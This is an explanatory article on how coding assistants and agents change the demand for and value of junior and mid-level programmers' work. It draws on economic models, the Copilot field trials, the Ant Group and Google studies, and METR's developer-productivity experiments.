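# How Generative Coding Assistants Affect the Value of Junior and Mid-Level Programmers' Work

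## What sets the market value of a programmer's work

Programmers turn a description of what a computer should do into instructions it can carry out. Employers have long hired beginners to write the simpler parts. Since 2021 they have also been able to buy software that writes code, using large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text and code to produce more of both. A coding assistant suggests or explains code while a person writes it. A coding agent plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input.

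The market value of a kind of work is what employers will pay for it and how much of it they will buy. Coding assistants' effect on the value of less experienced programmers' work depends partly on which tasks the assistants take over. It also depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper, which has little to do with AI.

### What developers do at each level

A junior developer is in a first job, usually with less than about three years' experience. Skills England's *Software development technician*, an official English occupation description that covers junior developers, describes them as working under supervision on standalone stages of a project. A mid-level developer has roughly three to seven years' experience and works independently but does not set the design. *Developer*, a job profile from the UK's Federation for Informatics Professionals (FEDIP), fits this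 level. It describes someone who delivers components of a product, writes well-tested code and finds faults in services already running. FEDIP's *Senior Developer* describes someone who joins components into a complete service, leads the development and understands the whole system well enough to teach it.

Say an online shop wants to sell gift cards. A senior developer decides where to store the balances and what should happen if two people spend the same card at the same moment. A mid-level developer builds the part that takes payment. A junior adds the box for the card number to the checkout page, writes a few tests, and fixes a bug that shows the balance in the wrong currency.

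Most of a junior programmer's share of the work is routine programming, turning a clear specification into working code by known methods. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, give minor bug fixes, routine implementation and debugging as examples of entry-level tasks that AI now does. But debugging is only partly routine. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, asked senior engineers for tasks that show what experience adds, and one described a web application stuck in an infinite loop with no visible error. Nobody can clearly specify the fix for such a bug until they have found the cause, which is the hard part.

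Writing code also takes up less of the week than outsiders tend to assume. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about sixteen activities. The typical developer spent about 12% of the week on meetings and communication, 11% on coding new features, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing colleagues' code. The other activities included security, documentation and customer support. The figures appear to be medians, so they need not sum to 100%. Only 8% of invited developers completed the survey, which ran during a company security drive. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a field study of 78 professionals over 3,148 working hours, which found that they spent about 58% of their time understanding existing code. Seniors spent a smaller share of their time on this than juniors did.

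The tools have steadily spread to the rest of that week's work. In 2021, GitHub Copilot could complete the line or function that a programmer had started. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, programmers could describe a problem in ordinary language and paste the answer into their code. Agents, according to Feng and colleagues, carry out the actions themselves, while the programmer mainly reviews, approves or rejects the changes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress with a "50% time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an uncertainty range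 of 5.3 to 66 hours for the second figure. METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Output, pay and headcount

In arguments about the effect of coding assistants, people mix up how much a developer produces, what a developer earns, and how many developers employers hire.

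Most experiments try to measure output per developer, usually as the time a task takes or the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) a person completes. A large gain on one task can be a small gain over the whole week. If coding new features takes 11% of the week and a tool halves that time, the developer saves 5.5% of the week. *Knowledge Activation* reports a similar mean saving of 2.6 hours, or about 6.5% of a forty-hour week. Agents that also read code, debug and write tests can help with much more of the week than feature coding alone.

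Programmers' pay doesn't necessarily rise with their output. If every programmer in an industry becomes twice as productive and competition then halves the price of each piece of software, revenue per programmer stays the same and employers have no new reason to offer raises. Pay can also hold steady while demand for programmers falls, because employers rarely cut the wages of existing staff and may hire fewer newcomers instead. Yu and Moon cite the Bank of Korea for this account of the South Korean market, in which sticky wages shift the adjustment onto people looking for a first job.

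Headcount can fall without anyone losing a job. Take a company with 100 junior developers, of whom 20 leave and 10 are promoted in an ordinary year. If it hires 15 replacements instead of the usual 30, it ends the year with 85 juniors and no dismissals. Economists call all departures, by dismissal or by choice, separations, and the better studies track them apart from hires. A drop in hiring immediately affects graduates looking for work, but juniors who already have jobs may not notice it.

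### Why higher productivity can lower or raise demand for labour

A tool is a substitute for a worker if it lowers demand for that worker, and a complement if it raises that demand. A tool can replace a worker at one task and still raise demand for that worker overall. Whether it is a substitute or a complement overall depends heavily on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases of something rise when its price falls by one percent.

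Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived the connection for cloth, and the steps carry over to software. Let *L* be the hours that programmers work and *A* the amount of software an hour yields, so that output is *A* × *L*. If firms compete, the price of software falls to the cost of the labour in it, *w*/*A*, where *w* is the hourly wage. Customers respond to the price. With a constant elasticity ε, their purchases are proportional to (*w*/*A*)^(−ε). Output has to equal purchases, so *A* × *L* is proportional to (*w*/*A*)^(−ε) as well. Dividing by *A* and holding the wage fixed leaves

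*L* proportional to *A*^(ε − 1).

Higher productivity means fewer hours for each piece of software, and it also means that customers buy more pieces. When ε is below 1 the saving in hours is the larger effect and employment falls. When ε is above 1 the extra purchases win. For a productivity gain of 25% (*A* = 1.25), the price falls by 20% and the results are these:

| Elasticity of demand | Software sold | Labour needed |
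|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | no change |
| 2 | +56% | +25% |

The formula assumes that firms pass the full saving from higher productivity on to customers through lower prices. If a firm with no serious rivals keeps the saving as profit, its customers have no reason to buy more, and it needs 20% fewer hours whatever the elasticity. Software that a company writes for its own use has no price, but a lower project cost has the same effect because managers can approve projects they used to turn down.

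Demand also becomes less elastic as a market fills up. Bessen's rough estimates of elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. He attributes this to people having many possible uses for a good and valuing them differently. Someone will pay a lot for a first set of clothes and much less for curtains. While cloth is expensive, each price cut opens up many new uses, but once most households have curtains, further cuts open up very few. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Later, the same kind of progress reduced employment.

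The value of programmers' work depends partly on whether demand for software can still grow substantially as prices fall, as demand for cloth could in 1810, or is mostly met, as demand for cloth was by 1995. There is a fair case that it can still grow, since many small businesses would like a program built around their own way of working but cannot afford one. But new uses take time to appear. Most uses of electricity came long after it had replaced the gas lamp, and new demand for software may also come too late to help a junior developer looking for work this year.

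Bessen's argument applies only where people still do part of the job, because his *A* multiplies human labour. If a machine does the whole job, extra demand for the product creates no demand for people. This condition matters more now than when he wrote. He found complete automation to be rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only elevator operators had largely disappeared through automation by 2010. He also limited his forecast to ten or twenty years, because AI might later replace many more occupations completely. Programming as a whole is still only partly automated, but a particular layer of it could be automated almost entirely, which is a good reason not to treat programmers as one kind of labour.

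### The same arithmetic by seniority

Suppose, using invented numbers, that routine coding makes up 70% of a junior developer's work, 50% of a mid-level developer's and 30% of a senior's, and that AI does half of that coding at every level. To produce the same software as before, employers need 35% less junior work, 25% less mid-level work and 15% less senior work. If cheaper software then raises output by 20%, demand for junior work falls to 0.65 × 1.2 = 0.78 of its original level, a 22% drop, and demand for senior work rises to 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, a 2% increase.

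| Level | Routine share | Work needed, same output | Work needed, output up 20% | Elasticity at which demand holds steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 70% | −35% | −22% | 1.50 |
| Mid-level | 50% | −25% | −10% | 1.00 |
| Senior | 30% | −15% | +2% | 0.56 |

The last column connects this to the formula, on the assumption that employers spend equal amounts on the three groups, the AI costs nothing, and the price of software falls by the full 25% saving in labour. At any elasticity between 0.56 and 1.50, the same tool raises demand for seniors and lowers it for juniors within one company. The 20% rise in output corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.63, near the bottom of that range.

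A routine share of 70% is probably too high if "routine coding" means only typing out new features, because Kumar and colleagues found that programmers spend little of their week on that. The figure is easier to defend if the term also covers simple fixes, tests and the reading that goes with them. A lower figure would make all the changes smaller, but juniors would still lose the most as long as their work is the most routine.

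### Two rival predictions

The example keeps each group on its own tasks, but a junior with a good assistant might take on work that used to need a senior, which would make junior labour worth more. Much of the disagreement about junior developers is over this possibility. The first Copilot experiments support the optimistic prediction, since they found the largest gains among less experienced developers. The pessimistic prediction is that the AI will do the junior's work itself, so the employer will no longer need the junior to do it. The observed fall in junior hiring fits the pessimistic prediction better.

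Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, put both predictions into one model. They line up a firm's tasks from simple to complex. Juniors do everything below some dividing line and seniors everything above it, because seniors' advantage grows with complexity. AI then changes demand for juniors in three ways:

- It automates the simplest tasks outright, which can only reduce junior work (displacement).
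- It speeds juniors up on the tasks they keep, which changes the hours those tasks need (productivity).
- It helps juniors more than seniors, so the dividing line moves up and juniors take over some senior tasks (reallocation).

The productivity effect has nearly the same form as Bessen's result. It multiplies hours on a surviving task by (1 + δ)^(σ − 1) and by a second factor that is never above 1. Here δ is the junior's gain from AI, and σ measures how easily the firm can substitute one kind of task for another. If software needs its tasks in fairly fixed proportions, as it needs both a checkout page and a payment system, then σ is below 1 and the firm uses fewer junior hours as juniors get faster. Reallocation is then the only effect that favors juniors.

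How far the line moves depends on how much more AI helps juniors than seniors, and on how quickly the work gets harder. If AI makes juniors 30% more productive and seniors 10% (again, invented figures), the line moves up to the task where seniors' advantage over juniors, measured without AI, is about 18% larger than at the old line (1.3/1.1). That may take in many tasks if difficulty rises gently, or hardly any if the next task up is redesigning the database. In the seniority example, if junior and senior hours start out equal, juniors would have to take over more than a fifth of the remaining senior work, and do it as fast as the seniors, to get back to where they began.

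Experiments that give two groups the same task cannot settle this because they hold fixed who does what. A junior can gain more than a senior on every task in the experiment and still lose the job because the firm has stopped giving those tasks to people. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model also has a large omission, which they acknowledge. It holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out the sales growth that Bessen's formula describes.

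*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI is better at junior programmers' tasks because it substitutes for codified knowledge and complements tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge, such as the syntax of a programming language or a standard way to sort a list, is written down and can be taught from text. It is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, and language models learn from the same texts. Tacit knowledge comes only with practice. According to Feng and colleagues, it includes knowing why a program is designed the way it is and having a sense of where to look first when something breaks.

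METR's recent results are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued fast progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in coding. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. But knowledge can move from one kind to the other. Developers now put some of their experience into writing by adding project files that describe how the code works and what agents should avoid.

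### How researchers test the predictions

Few employers publish which tasks they have handed to AI, so economists often start from AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or is being used for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use both types of measure. Eloundou and colleagues provide ratings, made with GPT-4, of how far a language model could do each task in O*NET, a US catalogue of what occupations involve. The Anthropic Economic Index counts what people ask Claude to do, and separates requests that hand over a task from requests for help with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues average the scores by occupation, sort occupations into five groups and compare employment across them. Programming is among the most exposed occupations on most such measures. A high score alone does not predict job losses, because AI may help people with a task that it could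 also do.

Another approach, difference-in-differences, compares employers that adopt AI with those that do not. It takes the change over time at adopting firms and subtracts the change at the others. If junior employment falls by 5% at adopters and rises by 3% at other firms (invented figures), the estimated effect is a fall of eight percentage points. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a general slump in technology hiring. The method works only if employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers cannot observe that directly, so they check whether the groups moved together before adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger, for instance, compare junior employment at adopting and other firms from 2015 onward, years before most of the adoption took place. Even if the earlier trends match, the estimate could still be wrong,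 because adopters tend to be larger, and a rise in interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom could have affected them differently.

Researchers define "junior" in different ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age from payroll records, with 22 to 25 as the youngest group. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a seniority score that a data company calculates from job title, work history and age, and they count everyone above the two lowest grades as senior. This puts most mid-level developers in the senior group, where a rise in demand for more senior developers could hide a fall in demand for mid-level ones.

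A difference-in-differences estimate also measures only how junior employment changes at adopting firms relative to other firms. If juniors whom adopting firms turn away find work at other firms, junior employment falls at adopting firms and rises at the others, so the estimate overstates how many junior jobs the economy has lost.

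## The first Copilot experiments and the gains of less experienced developers

The optimistic prediction about junior developers depends largely on the belief that AI helps novices most. That belief dates from 2023 and comes from a few studies, mostly of early coding assistants.

### A web server in JavaScript

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran what they believed was the first controlled experiment on AI and professional programmers' productivity. In May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available, they hired 95 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and randomly selected 45 to use Copilot. Everyone had to write the part of a simple JavaScript web server that reads a request and composes the reply. Work counted as finished once it passed twelve automatic tests, and pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending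 on speed. The freelancers without Copilot could still search the web and use Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

Thirty-five people in each group finished the task. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a saving of 55.8%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 21% to 89%. Copilot clearly helped on this task, but the size of the saving is very uncertain. The averages leave out the ten people with Copilot and the fifteen without it who did not finish, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

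The evidence about beginners is weaker. Peng and colleagues estimated that each extra year of programming experience cut the time saved by about eight minutes, but the p-value was 0.063, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. In the same analysis, people aged 25 to 44 and people who coded for more hours a day also saved more time. Both of those results met the threshold, but neither group seems to consist mainly of beginners. Participants had six years' experience on average, so most were probably not in their first job. Peng and colleagues wrote that Copilot might help people move into software careers if later studies confirmed the pattern.

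### Customer support

A study of customer support turned this hint into a general expectation. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that a chat assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14% on average, and by 34% among novices and less skilled agents. In the November 2024 version, the figures are 15% and 30%. The data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Its makers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The best agents solved no more problems than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Apart from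 a small pilot, the company did not assign access at random, so most of the evidence comes from a difference-in-differences comparison.

This was a surprise, because earlier waves of computing had mostly favored skilled and educated workers.

### Trials at three companies

Building the web server was an artificial task, so the next step was to test Copilot on developers' ordinary work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed trials that three companies had run on their own staff. They mainly measured how many pull requests each developer completed per week.

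| Company | Trial period | Developers | Who got Copilot | Effect on pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 1,746 | A random half, drawn partly by person and partly by team | +27% (13) |
| Accenture | July – Dec 2023 | 320 | A random 61%, with training and encouragement from managers | +18% (19) |
| An unnamed electronics manufacturer | Sept – Oct 2023 | 3,054 | Everyone, with teams invited in random order | +54% (43) |
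| All three | | 4,867 after exclusions | | +26% (10) |

The 95% confidence interval for the combined effect, about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. The combined estimate weights each trial by its precision, so Microsoft's trial gets almost two thirds of the weight, while the manufacturer's, which had most of the developers, gets about 6%.

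The estimate is imprecise despite the sample of almost 5,000 developers, partly because many developers complete no pull requests in a given week and partly because people were slow to try the tool. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up. Email reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but the trial ended early in April because people in the control group wanted Copilot too.

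To estimate the effect on developers who used Copilot, Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in use. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, for example, developers offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests. Use differed by an average of only about 18 percentage points, so the estimated effect per user is 22%. The division magnifies the noise along with the effect, and neither figure is statistically significant. The 27% in the table comes from giving more weight to the weeks when use differed most.

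Other estimates from the same research are lower. When Cui and colleagues ignored the random assignment and compared users with non-users over time, they found an increase of only 6%, though they consider the experimental figure more credible. Accenture abandoned another trial after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The estimate from that trial was −39%, with a standard error of 37, and including it would lower the combined effect to 21%.

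Only Microsoft supplied the data needed to compare juniors with seniors. Copilot raised completed pull requests by 40% among developers in junior grades and by 7% among those in senior grades. The increase was 39% among developers who had been at the company for less than the median time (somewhere between two and four years) and 13% among the rest. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.13 and p = 0.21), although the junior and newer developers also gained more on two other measures of output. Time at Microsoft is also a poor measure of experience, since someone who joined after fifteen years elsewhere counts as new.

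The juniors' advantage is significant in one comparison. Among everyone offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, pull requests rose by 13% for juniors and fell by 8% for seniors. But juniors were also more likely to take up the tool, so this comparison reflects both how much it helped and how many people used it. It is also hard to see why merely being offered Copilot would reduce senior developers' output by 8%, and at least part of that gap may be chance. The trial registry entry, *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work* (2024), dates from after the trials ended, so it did not commit the researchers in advance to any particular way of splitting the sample.

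### Ant Group and Google

The sharpest split by experience comes from *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a study of the Chinese technology company Ant Group. In September 2023, the company gave its own coding assistant to 335 programmers in two departments. Compared with similar programmers in other departments, they produced 55% more lines of code. Those with a year's experience or less produced 67% more. The increase was not statistically significant among programmers with more than a year's experience, a group that includes many people whom other employers would call juniors. Lines of code can overstate the benefit of a tool that writes code, although Gambacorta and colleagues attribute only about a third of the increase to lines that came directly from the assistant.

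By then the belief that AI helps less experienced workers most had spread well beyond research on programmers. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements wrote that AI tends to equalize performance at work, and put junior developers' gains at 21–67%. The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* summarized the Copilot trials and the customer-support study for members of Congress, and warned that much was still unknown. A later study of about 170,000 developers found that the gains went almost entirely to experienced ones, but its co-author Johannes Wachs described the opposite result as "a common expectation", according to Corvinus University of Budapest.

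The Google trial reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) did not fit the pattern. In the summer of 2024, the researchers asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a logging service to an existing program, which meant editing ten files in unfamiliar code. A randomly chosen half used three AI features and averaged 96 minutes, compared with 114 for the others. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, the researchers estimated a time saving of 21%, with a confidence interval from a 40% saving to a 3% increase.

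Engineers in higher grades appeared to save slightly more time with AI than those in lower grades, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.71). Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI could not yet close a skill gap on a complex task. That may be true, but this result is too weak to need an explanation, and they acknowledge that their sample was too small to compare groups reliably. Google's result therefore doesn't confirm that juniors gain most, but it doesn't show that seniors do either. Engineers who coded for five or more hours a day also seemed to gain more, as the heavy coders in Peng and colleagues' experiment did. This difference was not significant either, but it makes sense if people who code all day spot bad suggestions faster.

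### Why novices might gain most

The simplest explanation is that beginners have more to look up. A developer who has formatted hundreds of dates in JavaScript knows the command, while a newcomer has to search for it, read several answers and work out which one applies. Copilot suggests a likely answer straight away.

An assistant can also pass on other people's practices. The best evidence comes from the customer-support study. After agents got the tool, the less skilled ones began to write more like the most skilled. The tool also saved more time on the problems an agent had met least often (15%, against 10% for the most familiar ones). When it went down, agents who had used it for a few months still worked faster than before they got it. They had apparently learned something, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. It is less clear that Copilot does the same for programmers,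 because it learned from a huge collection of public code on GitHub, and nobody had picked out the work of their company's best programmers for it to imitate.

Developers accept assistants' suggestions at about the same rate whatever their experience. At Microsoft, newer staff accepted 25.4% of suggestions and longer-serving staff 24.3%. At Ant Group, the rate was between 15% and 20% at every level of experience. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) treats the acceptance rate as a sign of productivity, and reports that it was still rising after six months of Copilot use. But accepting a suggestion does not prove that it helped, since the best customer-support agents followed more of their assistant's suggestions over time even though the quality of their work had slipped.

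The larger difference is in how much people use the tools. Over eight weeks, Ant Group's programmers with less than two years' experience sent the assistant about 900 requests each, while those with more than five years sent about 450. Gambacorta and colleagues conclude that seniors gained less because they used the assistant less. If so, the juniors' advantage could shrink as seniors use it more. But seniors may also have used it less because that kind of assistant could do less of their work.

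*Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that AI narrows gaps between people when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its answers are reliably good. The gaps can widen when users have to judge the answers themselves. Management consultants, for instance, were less likely to reach the right answer with AI than without it on a task beyond the model's abilities. The web-server experiment was close to the best case for beginners because they could rely on the twelve tests for much of the judging.

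### Do larger gains make novices more valuable?

There is a reasonable argument that these gains make juniors more valuable to employers. In a hypothetical example, a junior costs $6,000 a month and completes 10 pull requests, while a senior costs $10,000 and completes 20 of the same kind. Each pull request costs the employer $600 from the junior and $500 from the senior. Under the Microsoft estimates, the junior would complete 14, at $429 each, and the senior 21.4, at $467 each. Because the junior's pull requests would now be cheaper than the senior's, a sensible employer would hire more juniors.

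This result is fragile, because if a junior's pull request costs $50 more in review time than a senior's, the junior's cost rises to $479 and the senior is cheaper again. The example also treats all pull requests as alike, although Microsoft's juniors and seniors were doing work suited to their grades. A 40% increase in simple fixes may be worth less than a 7% increase in changes to the payment system.

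Cui and colleagues argue that pull requests are a reasonable measure because each company's conventions keep their size fairly stable. Reviewers at Microsoft also approved a larger share of them after developers adopted Copilot, which is some evidence against a fall in quality. At Accenture, however, the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. The argument supports using pull requests to compare amounts of code more than to measure the code's value. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed developers on GitHub who adopted autocomplete tools. Lines of code rose by 228%, saved code changes by 36% and software releases by only 10%. They attribute the smaller increases to later steps that people still have to do, such as review. Two of the three also worked on the Copilot trials, so this is partly a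 correction by the same researchers. If review is already the bottleneck, a junior who submits 40% more code mainly adds to the backlog of code waiting for review.

In the web-server task, every participant received instructions specifying which error code to return in each case, and tests that showed when the job was done. At work, a more senior developer would often have to write those instructions. Peng and colleagues chose a standard task because it allowed precise measurement, and they called for research on larger, collaborative projects. But clear instructions and automatic tests also make a task easy to hand to a coding agent without involving a junior developer.

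Commercial interest is a smaller worry. Microsoft owns GitHub, and three quarters of the web-server study's authors worked at the two companies. The paper on the company trials had six authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft. Mert Demirer, an MIT economist who co-wrote both papers, told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the later trials while he and his co-authors analyzed the data. This addresses doubts about the analysis better than doubts about the design. Paradis and colleagues were also testing Google's own tools, which they acknowledge as a risk. A vendor has a clear reason to want a large average gain but less reason to care whether juniors or seniors gain more, so I expect any bias to affect mainly the average.

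A narrower gap between juniors and seniors can also lower the reward for skill. If a tool lets someone with one year's experience do work that used to require three, employers have many more people to choose from, and competition lowers pay. Juniors then produce more but are easier to replace. Mid-level developers may have more to lose, because much of their advantage over juniors is being able to write working code without help. There are signs of this among freelancers. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA analyzed 2.26 million Upwork contracts and, according to UX Tigers, found that credentials and reputation now carry less weight in hiring.

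Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond did not claim that their result would raise novices' pay or employment. In the 2024 version of their paper, they roughly calculated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. They wrote that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by developing AI that replaces them, and later data on junior developers' hiring look more like replacement. Managers told them that some agents had probably earned larger bonuses thanks to the tool, but warned that the extra pay might not last because companies commonly raise targets when too many agents meet them.

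## Experienced developers and coding agents

The first Copilot experiments mostly tested tools that completed a line or a function. By 2025, developers could give an agent a whole task, and METR, the nonprofit that produced the time-horizon estimates, began testing how AI affected skilled programmers on work they would have done anyway.

### METR's trial on real projects

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. They typically had over a decade of experience and had worked on their project for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for contributions.

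Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. All developers reported their own hours, including any spent on changes reviewers requested.

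The Copilot trials at three companies mainly counted pull requests, and a developer can raise that count by splitting one piece of work into several pull requests. The developers in METR's study chose each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so they couldn't inflate the result this way.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

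There is good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much AI helps them. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, the median reported increase in the value of their work from AI was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR itself was skeptical of the size of this increase.

Becker and colleagues looked at twenty possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. Many of the factors they found evidence for were specific to the setting. Someone who has worked on a program for five years often knows where a fix belongs, while the model starts without that information. The web-server experiment had nearly the opposite setting, a small new program with full instructions. METR's trial included no junior developers, so it can't show whether AI would have slowed them down too.

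Software engineer Simon Willison suspected that the developers were still learning to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points to the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was 38% faster with AI, though it concedes that one person proves little. Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, replied to Willison that participants in some studies with positive results had no more experience with the tools being tested. He added that over 90% of the trial's participants had reasonable experience prompting language models, and that most outside reviewers had considered this the important skill until they saw the results.

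Inexperience probably matters but may not be the whole explanation. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers worked with and without an agent on two days. Only one task, a repetitive one, went at least as well with the agent as without AI on both days. From the first day to the second, the agent's disadvantage shrank in code quality and readability but mostly remained in whether the code worked as intended.

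### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks.

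| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

If the new figures are accurate, the returning developers went from losing time to saving it in less than a year, though both of the later confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the new figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

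Recruitment was the first problem, because the trial randomly assigned work to be done with or without AI, and a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept more developers away.

The developers who did join could still choose which tasks to submit. In a survey, 30% to 50% of them said they had held some tasks back because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

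Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand, and AI saves 5% on each of them. The tenth takes twenty hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 19, but if the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR will measure a saving of 5% instead of about 50%.

More data went missing after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look quicker than it was. Recording time also became harder because developers often did something else while an agent ran. Some also said the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the results of similar tasks weren't always comparable.

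METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. The size of the error is unknown, but METR notes that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the public data and found an overall time saving of 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean high, but even 20% could be too low if the missing tasks include many that AI can do in a tenth of the time.

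METR has since tried to get around the refusals by letting everyone use AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on November 30, describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

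The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also tested just one research task with an easily measured result, and METR reviews notes like this one less thoroughly than its main research. Even so, such a large difference between two models suggests that estimates from 2025, including METR's, are out of date.

### Specifying and judging

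A coding agent writes most of the code, so the developer mainly has to specify the work and judge the result. Many researchers expect this to favor experienced developers, because both tasks depend on knowing how the program should behave and where it is likely to break.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let *s* be the time a person needs to write the instructions, *c* the time to check the result, and *p* the probability that the result is good enough to keep. If the person has to start again after each failure, they need 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time per finished task is

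(*s* + *c*) / *p*.

The agent saves the person time only if this is less than the time the task would take by hand. The table uses invented figures, in minutes.

| Developer and agent | *s* | *c* | *p* | Time with agent | Time by hand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project veteran, weak agent | 10 | 20 | 40% | 75 | 60 | +25% |
| Project veteran, strong agent | 10 | 20 | 80% | 38 | 60 | −38% |
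| Junior, strong agent | 20 | 40 | 50% | 120 | 150 | −20% |

The first row resembles METR's 2025 trial. An experienced developer who could fix the bug in an hour spends longer than that explaining it to the agent and checking its failed attempts. With a better agent, a developer of the same skill saves time.

The junior's time also falls, but by a smaller percentage. The junior gives vaguer instructions, so the same agent fails more often, and the junior takes longer to check each attempt. The veteran was 2.5 times as fast as the junior by hand and is 3.2 times as fast with the strong agent.

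The formula probably makes the junior look better than they are, because it assumes that people catch every mistake. Suppose an agent writes the payment code for the online shop's gift cards, and the code lets two customers spend the same balance. A junior who doesn't notice the bug will finish sooner than a senior who sends the code back, but the shop will later lose money because of it.

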